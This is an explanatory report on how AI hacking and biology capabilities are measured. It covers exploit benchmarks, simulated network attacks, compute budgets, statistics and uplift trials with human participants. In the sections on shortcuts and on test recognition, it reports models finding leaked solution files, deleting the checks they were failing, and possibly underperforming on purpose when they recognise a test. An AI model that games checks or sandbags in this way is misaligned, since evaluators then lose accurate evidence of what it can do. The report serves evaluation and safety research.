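Crashing a program is usually far short of controlling it, so researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd designed ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets. It uses 41 past flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, a program checks for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. It repeats the more advanced checks under randomised conditions so that a memorised answer won't pass. In results Cheng and colleagues published in May 2026, Mythos Preview reached the final stage on 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model reached it on any flaw with the standard set-up.

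America's CAISI ran ExploitBench itself, along with CTF-Archive, its own public set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 appears slightly ahead on the puzzles, but the gap is small enough to be chance, given CAISI's margins of error. Mythos Preview has a clear lead on ExploitBench. The puzzle scores alone don't show this lead, which is the biggest difference between the two models.

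By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI pooled five attempts at each flaw and ran the test on its own systems, so the score isn't strictly comparable with CAISI's figures. OpenAI also thinks contamination may have inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from the past and succeeded with that.

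OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. The score fell to 39%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release by the technology company noze. Memorization may not account for the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder or the measure stricter. OpenAI says Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported, so it can't have remembered them.

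ExploitGym, the benchmark on which Mythos Preview captured those 226 flags, covers a wider range of software. It has 898 flaws and gives no credit for partial progress. For the main comparison, its developers turned off standard security protections and allowed two hours per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15 flaws on the official count, while *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) lists 157 for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's 157 is 17% of the total, but the developers told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the required way. If the maximum is about 584, the midpoint of that range, Mythos Preview's score rises to 27%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported better results from newer models.

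Automated tests are weaker at measuring how well models find software flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code, so it counted the flaws that companies reported. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic's partners got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them, and a count of discoveries can't rule that out.

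### Attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into a company usually involves many steps on many machines, and even hard puzzles test those steps separately. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to find and complete the whole sequence. AISI introduced two in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

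Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 times out of 10 in May, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 times. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be due to chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower 3 times, which is a clearer sign of progress because no model had completed it before.

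The earlier failure at Cooling Tower shows that a model can fail a long test before reaching some of the skills it covers. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way to the industrial ones, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, has a similar benchmark called CyScenarioBench, made up of ten long scenarios. A run counts as a success only if the model completes the whole scenario. In Epoch AI's comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 36.7%. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at least once in nine of the ten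 scenarios.

These abilities soon spread beyond the leading companies. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI reached the same conclusion on its short tasks but found a gap of nearly seven months on its ranges. It treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

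### How quickly the public tests ran out

In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that its agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 the company considered the benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells continuous AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if customers think the free alternatives are worthless. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts, so the claim isn't about models as their developers release them. Axios published no scores to support it.

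The claim is still roughly right about the older benchmarks. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both CVE-Bench and its internal capture-the-flag set because they were saturated. It was too early to write off public testing altogether, since ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in spring 2026 and at first separated the leading models well. But a model got full marks on ExploitBench after only about four months, and SRE-Bench was saturated even sooner. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program works without seeing its source code. Its 262 cases are based on 19 privately written programs, so contamination shouldn't be a problem. When OpenAI first included it in a system card, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the cases within four tries, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

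Saturated tests caused confusion in spring 2026. Many people thought GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, partly because both scored near the maximum on the benchmarks then in use and partly because some results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. After adding newer benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The Frontier Model Forum argued in testimony that, given the overall trend, the latest abilities should not have been surprising. That seems fair for the direction of progress, but a seven-month jump is hard to predict when models already score near the maximum on most available tests.

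### Testing on real systems

Irregular responded to saturation in June 2026 by releasing a benchmark without planted flaws. *FrontierCyber* describes tests on current phones, databases, routers and other products, with their normal defences in place where possible. The model gets a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file, but no hint about how to reach it. A hidden flag still proves success. Because every model has the same goal and starting point, evaluators can compare results, which they can't easily do when researchers have a model attack whatever software interests them.

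The disadvantage is that nobody knows in advance how hard each challenge is, or whether it is possible at all. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the code and how thoroughly experts have already examined it, then checks its predictions against what models manage to do. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
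|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels don't yet match how hard the challenges are for models. The improvement between models is more informative than the labels, because both were tested on the same version of the benchmark. The Elite result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only seven challenges at that level.

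FrontierCyber will also be poor at measuring trends over years. Products change, makers fix the flaws that models find, and new discoveries may become public within months. Irregular therefore says that a comparison is valid only if both models are tested on the same version at the same time. Older benchmarks with fixed tasks avoid this problem, but models can learn the answers.

### What the simulations leave out

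AISI's ranges have no defensive software or security staff trying to stop the attack, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. This makes the ranges easier to attack than a well-run company network. AISI says it is building harder ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

Some tests already include an opponent. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) has attack-and-defence contests, in which competitors try to break into one another's systems while protecting their own. AI agents succeeded in 20–40% of these in October 2025, but the models tested are now well out of date. AISI has also tried recent models in a defended cloud environment, a copy of its own research platform. In two weeks, the models helped staff find several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But the exercise was meant to find weaknesses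 so that staff could fix them, and it doesn't show whether an outsider could have used them without anyone noticing.

Detection is probably the most important gap, and the little evidence available suggests that models are improving more slowly at avoiding it. In the evasion category of Irregular's set of 22 shorter tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra scored 100% in the other two categories, which cover attacking networks and exploiting flaws. One category in one company's benchmark is limited evidence, but it suggests that a model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden. Irregular says it could also add a version of FrontierCyber in which the model must reach its goal without triggering alerts.

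Benchmarks have made more progress on measuring cost. *BountyBench* (2025) uses 25 real systems and 40 bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws. The bounties range from $10 to $30,485, so evaluators can express a model's success in money instead of as a share of tasks. Anthropic's SCONE-bench simulates theft from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. On 12 contracts that real attackers exploited in 2026, after the models' training data ended, Mythos Preview could take $35 million in simulated money, given eight tries at each.

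The price of running the model seems unlikely to deter an attacker. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. That is very little for work that would take an expert 20 hours, though neither model had finished the range. The figures also exclude what an attacker would spend getting into the network and the risk of getting caught.

It is still difficult to reproduce the length of a real attack. AISI notes that real attacks can take human experts days or weeks, but even its longer range represents only 20 hours of expert work. CyScenarioBench addresses part of the problem by testing whether a model can recover from setbacks during a long attack. None of the tests described here shows whether a model could stay inside a network for weeks while people were looking for it.

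### Whether high scores mean danger to well-defended organisations

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab*, on the use of AI in government cyber defence, also warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

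OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI based the rating partly on trials supervised by its security experts, who had the model attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without suggesting how. After 29 hours, the model had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

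Irregular tested the same model and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its targets and conditions differed from OpenAI's, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In OpenAI's trials, the model had the source code, access to the web and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. A success under those conditions shows what the model can do with generous support, even though it failed in Irregular's tests. But two products are a small sample for a definition that requires "many" systems, so the Critical rating depends on expert judgement as well as on the scores.

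Attacking an organisation takes more than defeating a hardened browser. A careful company assumes that some of its software has unknown flaws, so it uses monitoring, restricted access and separate networks to limit what an intruder can do once inside. In the operating-system trial, the model gained greater control of a machine on which it could already run programs. A real attacker would first have needed to gain that access. Neither OpenAI's trials nor the public benchmarks show a model getting past all of these protections while defenders respond.

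High scores are therefore good evidence of danger to organisations with weak security, but they don't establish that a model could take over a well-defended one. They still give well-defended organisations a reason to worry, because these use the same browsers, phones and databases as everyone else and can't install a fix for a flaw that only the attacker knows about. If models make such flaws easy to find and exploit, every organisation will have to rely more on detecting intruders, which is what current tests measure least.

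## Why the same model can get different scores

A benchmark score depends on both the model and how the test is run. Several research groups have measured how much a score changes when they keep the model the same and vary something else.

### Computing budget

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Evaluators usually cap how many tokens a model may use on each task, because an agent that gets stuck can otherwise keep running at great expense. A model that reaches the cap before finishing scores zero, the same as a model that couldn't do the task at all. In March 2026 AISI pointed out that evaluators who set such caps are assuming a bigger budget wouldn't change the result much, and warned that this might no longer be true of hacking tasks.

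AISI published a fuller test of the assumption in July. *More compute, more capability* reports that models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Token caps had a much larger effect on the time horizon because they mostly cut off the longest tasks. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

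The same model can score differently with different token budgets because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI found this pattern in 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, even when it counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. Agents use thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute and millions on work that takes an hour. No model finished The Last Ones, a 20-hour simulated attack on a company, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

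A low cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models get more out of a large budget than older ones. AISI used a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. With a cap of 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper. If the same increase applied to the earlier estimate, which covers a slightly longer period, horizons would be doubling about every three months.

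The size of the effect varies a great deal between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind the post, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. They kept the methods simple. Models got larger budgets, could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room, and could submit up to 999 answers. On the five benchmarks outside hacking, the average gains over the budgets that published tests typically use were:

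| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
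| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The paper's two software gains are smaller than the gain of about 25% that the post reports on the same benchmarks because the paper starts counting later. The post starts at 1 million tokens, while the paper starts at the upper end of what published tests already allow, by which point models have made most of the improvement. The mathematics figure is rough because it comes from 12 problems and varied widely.

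Scores on HealthBench hardly changed even with a computing budget hundreds of times larger. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. If so, tests with small budgets probably underestimate hacking ability more than biological ability. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. However, none of the seven benchmarks covers biological weapons, and a task such as writing code for a laboratory robot may respond to extra computing more like a software task than a medical one.

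Their scoring rule also favours the models. A task counted as solved if any submission was right, and in half the runs on non-hacking tasks the model learned after each submission whether it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. When the team counted only the first or last answer, scores without feedback fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. Counting any correct submission is reasonable for hacking, because attackers can usually tell when a break-in has worked, but someone who asks for laboratory advice and gets five different answers may be unable to tell which is right.

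Evaluators can be more confident in a low score if a larger token budget no longer raises it. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI saw no such plateau in seven models released up to February 2026. The later paper, which allowed 100 million tokens, found a plateau for two of the five models it tested on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably levelled off because it couldn't do the harder steps, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of them. AISI now wants to set minimum budgets for its tests by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks.

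### Prompts, tools and settings

Computing is only one part of elicitation. Better supporting tools can raise a score sharply, as in the case that Barnett and Thiergart cite, and further training can bring out abilities that a developer tried to exclude. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a genomic model whose developers kept viruses that infect people out of its training data. After other researchers retrained it on data from such viruses, it showed modest ability on a task involving one of them, which a test of the original model alone would have missed.

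The company that runs a model can lower its score by compressing the model to save memory or limiting how much text the model can take in at once. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare their first results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

Elicitation can also make a model seem more capable than it is. If evaluators adjust a prompt until the model does well on certain questions, then report its score on those same questions, the score partly reflects how well the prompt suits them. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests trying ideas on two to five questions, refining the method on 70–80% of the questions, and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

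That works well for a benchmark with a thousand questions. Cybench has 40 puzzles, so the final score would depend on only 8 to 12 of them, too few to tell most leading models apart. The Network says its percentages are a rule of thumb, and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

### Contamination and shortcuts

Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. It's hard to say by how much, because evaluators rarely have two versions of a test that differ only in whether the model could have seen them. The two versions of ExploitBench, for example, may also differ in difficulty.

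Models have more opportunities to take shortcuts in agentic tests than in question sets because they can explore the computer they are working on. The Network mentions models that searched for benchmark answers online, found solution files left in the test environment, or removed the checks they were failing. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits frequently find exploitable test software and contamination in widely used agent benchmarks. The same audits find unreliable grading programs, which can also lower a model's score by rejecting correct work.

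A model can score well on some tests that use biological sequences without understanding the biology. Suppose a test asks a model to separate harmful proteins from harmless ones, and the harmful ones in the collection happen to be shorter. A program that measured only length would do well. Evaluators can check for this problem by giving the same test to a very simple program. If the simple program scores almost as well as the model, the test is poor evidence that the model understands what the proteins do.

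The risk is greatest when a program also judges the answer. SPIKE-Bench's toxicity filter is based on a protein's composition, so an output could pass because its composition resembles a toxin's, even if it would not be toxic. Chan and colleagues treat predicting a protein's function, designing a working protein and producing a viable organism as separate achievements, and success at a sequence task may not show that a model can do even the first.

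### Chance and the choice of questions

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published by NIST as AI 800-3) distinguishes two things the 70% could estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on those 100 questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions. Anyone who uses a score to say that a model is good at virology is making a claim about generalized accuracy.

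Models produce their answers partly at random, so a second run can give a different score on the same questions. This makes both kinds of accuracy uncertain. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. If a test has *n* questions and the model tries each one *k* times, the variance of the estimate of generalized accuracy is

*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*)

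where *B* is how much the model's success rate varies from one question to another, and *W* is the average variation between its attempts at the same question. For benchmark accuracy, only the second term applies. Repeating the test shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so evaluators who want to know about the wider class eventually need more questions.

Two invented models show the difference. Each takes a 100-question test ten times and averages 70%:

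| Invented model | 95% interval for these 100 questions | 95% interval for similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always gets the same 70 right | Exactly 70% | 61–79% |
| Has a 70% chance on every question | 67–73% | 67–73% |

The first model's score never changes, so evaluators learn no more about its ability on new questions from ten runs than from one. They could easily mistake the identical scores for a sign that the test is very precise.

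Keller and colleagues applied their methods to 22 leading models on three general benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This matters when a developer argues that a new model is safe because it scored below an older one. The new model may have done worse on the questions asked, but that does not establish that it is less capable on the wider class of questions.

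A generalized linear mixed model estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together. It usually gives narrower margins of error than simple averaging, but requires more assumptions. It can also expose problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. Irregular's difficulty labels for FrontierCyber had a similar weakness.

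These calculations deal only with random error. They rely on the questions being a fair sample of the wider class, but experts write the questions they happen to think of and can mark. A narrow interval can therefore still miss the true score for that class.

The second model in the table has a problem similar to one that Princeton researchers raised with NIST in March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which each model attempted each task five times. The same agent often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another under identical conditions, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings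 preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks, and they don't say how much a typical score varies between runs.

An organisation that relies on an AI agent needs it to succeed consistently, while an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would be useless for handling customers' refunds, but it would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That is a serious ability in hacking, where trying again takes little effort as long as nobody notices the failures. In a biology laboratory, each failure can use up weeks of work and materials that are hard to replace. Evaluators who report only an average success rate therefore risk understating the danger from hacking more than the danger from biology.

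### Models that recognise a test

Test questions sometimes contain cues that give them away, and a model may behave differently when it notices them. It will look safer than it would be with real users if it becomes more careful, or less capable than it is if it deliberately does badly. The Network does not estimate how large these effects are. It says evaluators should report any case in which a model writes that it is being tested, but warns that a model may recognise a test without writing so. How to measure this unwritten recognition is still an open question.

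The remedies for other errors wouldn't necessarily help if a model was deliberately underperforming. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens might not improve its score, and evaluators could mistake the unchanged score for a real limit on its ability. Repeating the test would only narrow the margin of error around a score that was too low.

Deliberate underperformance is a bigger problem for evidence that a model lacks a capability than for evidence that it has one. A model can fail on purpose at a task it could do, but to fake a success, such as breaking into a computer, it would have to fool the grading program. The biology and hacking scores described so far don't establish that any model underperformed deliberately. But developers who rely on a low score have to give some reason to think that the model was trying.

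### What the new guidance asks of evaluators

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. According to Princeton University's comment, it recommends that evaluators state what they want to learn, choose suitable benchmarks, document their settings, look for bugs, report uncertainty and qualify their claims. It suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. It also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did, as an emerging practice.

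The Network completed its own guidance in July. Singapore's AI safety institute hosts a copy, but the document is the joint work of ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the group's first best-practice document. It builds on the NIST draft and gives outside evaluators more detail about elicitation. They should record the exact model version, the provider, the reasoning setting and whether safeguards were on, and keep complete logs. The two documents would help with some errors much more than others:

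| Source of error | What the Network asks evaluators to do | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small computing budget | Report reasoning settings and how they combine repeated attempts | Readers can see some of the limits, but the score stays too low |
| Prompts tuned to the final questions | Keep separate questions for the final score | Removes most of the error if there are enough questions |
| Contamination | Consider the risk and prefer tests with private questions or answers | Reduces it, but makes the test harder for outsiders to check |
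| Shortcuts | Switch off unnecessary internet access, isolate the test and search the logs | Should catch the familiar kinds |
| Chance | Repeat each question and publish margins of error | Makes the error visible; reducing it may take more questions |
| Test recognition | Report it when a model mentions being tested | Misses silent recognition |

Some of this advice is older. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) had already recommended preparing for contamination and using statistical methods to compare models.

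The Network's document has the least coverage of how larger budgets affect scores, the source of error that AISI measured most thoroughly. It excludes agentic tests and refers readers elsewhere for the effect of budgets, which the Network considers more relevant to agents. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish scores across a range of budgets and to compare old and new models at the same budget. This would improve hacking tests, but long runs are expensive. The Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, and which steps evaluators should put first if they can't afford them all.

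There is a similar disagreement about repeated runs. The NIST draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but researchers at Princeton University want to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The researchers are probably right when a score will decide what safeguards a model gets, because one failed run can't show whether a model always fails a task or only usually fails it.

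As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have finalised AI 800-2. Comments closed on 31 March, and the Network's guidance still cited the initial public draft in July. On 24 November, NIST released a draft on another kind of test, which measures how much AI helps people. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) and will take comments on it until 22 February 2027.

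## Trials with people who have AI help

NIST's November draft concerns uplift trials, which are the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices. They then randomly assign each person to a group that can use both the model and the internet or to a comparison group that can use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent, training and motivation, so if one does much better, the model is the most likely reason. Researchers should choose which outcome to measure before they see any results, and the people who judge the work shouldn't know which group it came from.

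A trial can still miss a real effect. Its statistical power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, depends on how many people take part and how often people succeed without help. When success is rare, even doubling the success rate adds only a few successes in a small trial, too few to distinguish from luck.

In biology, trials with people who have AI help are the main outside check on what test scores mean, because they can measure whether people turn a model's answers into working experiments.

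### Trials that judge written plans

Most early trials asked people only to write plans. In a study that the research organisation RAND published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the model had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least this large 64% of the time. With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people that found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4. Both results are now mostly of historical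 interest.

Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran a more elaborate trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants planned with the model from the start. Others planned without it, and some of those then used it to revise their plans, so the team could measure how much it helped with creating a plan and with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. By one measure, the team found expert-level instructions in all four domains, but it confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Red-teaming without a comparison group would have revealed the expert-level instructions, but not that the improvement was confirmed in only one domain.

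Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 was much smaller. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring bioweapons. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. People with Claude did notably better, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to add safeguards.

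Anthropic hasn't published the rubric, so it is hard to say what the scores mean. The internet group averaged 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was a fivefold improvement, or 125%, so on a scale that ends at 100%, even perfect plans wouldn't have reached it. Readers also can't tell what the plans lost marks for. A plan that scored 60% might be close to workable if the missing steps were easy to look up, while one that scored 90% might be useless if a single missing step was enough to make the attack fail. Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since a list of everything a plan needs would help an attacker. But it could say how it weighted the steps, and whether missing one would make the attack fail, without naming them.

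The choice of comparison group matters as much as the marking. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either the company's new Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the study isn't statistically significant, but concludes that neither model offers material help. Comparing two models can't establish that by itself, because both might help their users equally. Reflection would also need a group with internet access but no AI, or strong evidence that all the plans were unworkable.

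### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of physical laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group.

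Participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, with safety filters switched off. The group also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out in August.

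Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it, but the result is evidence against a fivefold or tenfold improvement.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual rates were so low, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

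The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance (p = 0.059). In that task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but looking only at people who kept attending can upset the balance that random assignment created. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When the team pooled all five tasks after the trial, it estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

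Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people beforehand, including superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecasts for completing the core tasks were:

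| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists overestimated both groups the most, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

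### What the laboratory result says about newer models

Some people thought the result confirmed that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that researchers from SecureBio and RAND later tested these explanations by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

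Rodriguez and colleagues examined one part of the cloning task that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded at the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. They found that many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original count.

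Bad advice therefore explains some of the failures that observers had attributed to poor manual skill. It can't explain all of them, because 17 people failed even with the right materials and a suitable method. The 41% figure may also overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who planned well may have been better at the practical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, and that the older models handled poorly written prompts much worse. So the trial is only weak evidence that a model from late 2026 would fail to help a novice, because newer models have removed at least one of the known obstacles. The trial is also far from showing that newer models would succeed, since a novice with perfect written advice can still contaminate a sample.

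The internet-only result will stay useful longer than the comparison with AI, because it doesn't depend on any model. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with current models, researchers could compare that with the internet-only baseline of about 7%. After seeing the first result, the forecasters predicted that only 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, though they hadn't seen the analysis of the transcripts.

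### Novices at a computer

Novices get much more help from AI when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for those with it, or about three and a half times as high. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the change.

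Some of the average scores were:

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| ABC-Bench, designing DNA fragments | 17% | 78% | not reported |
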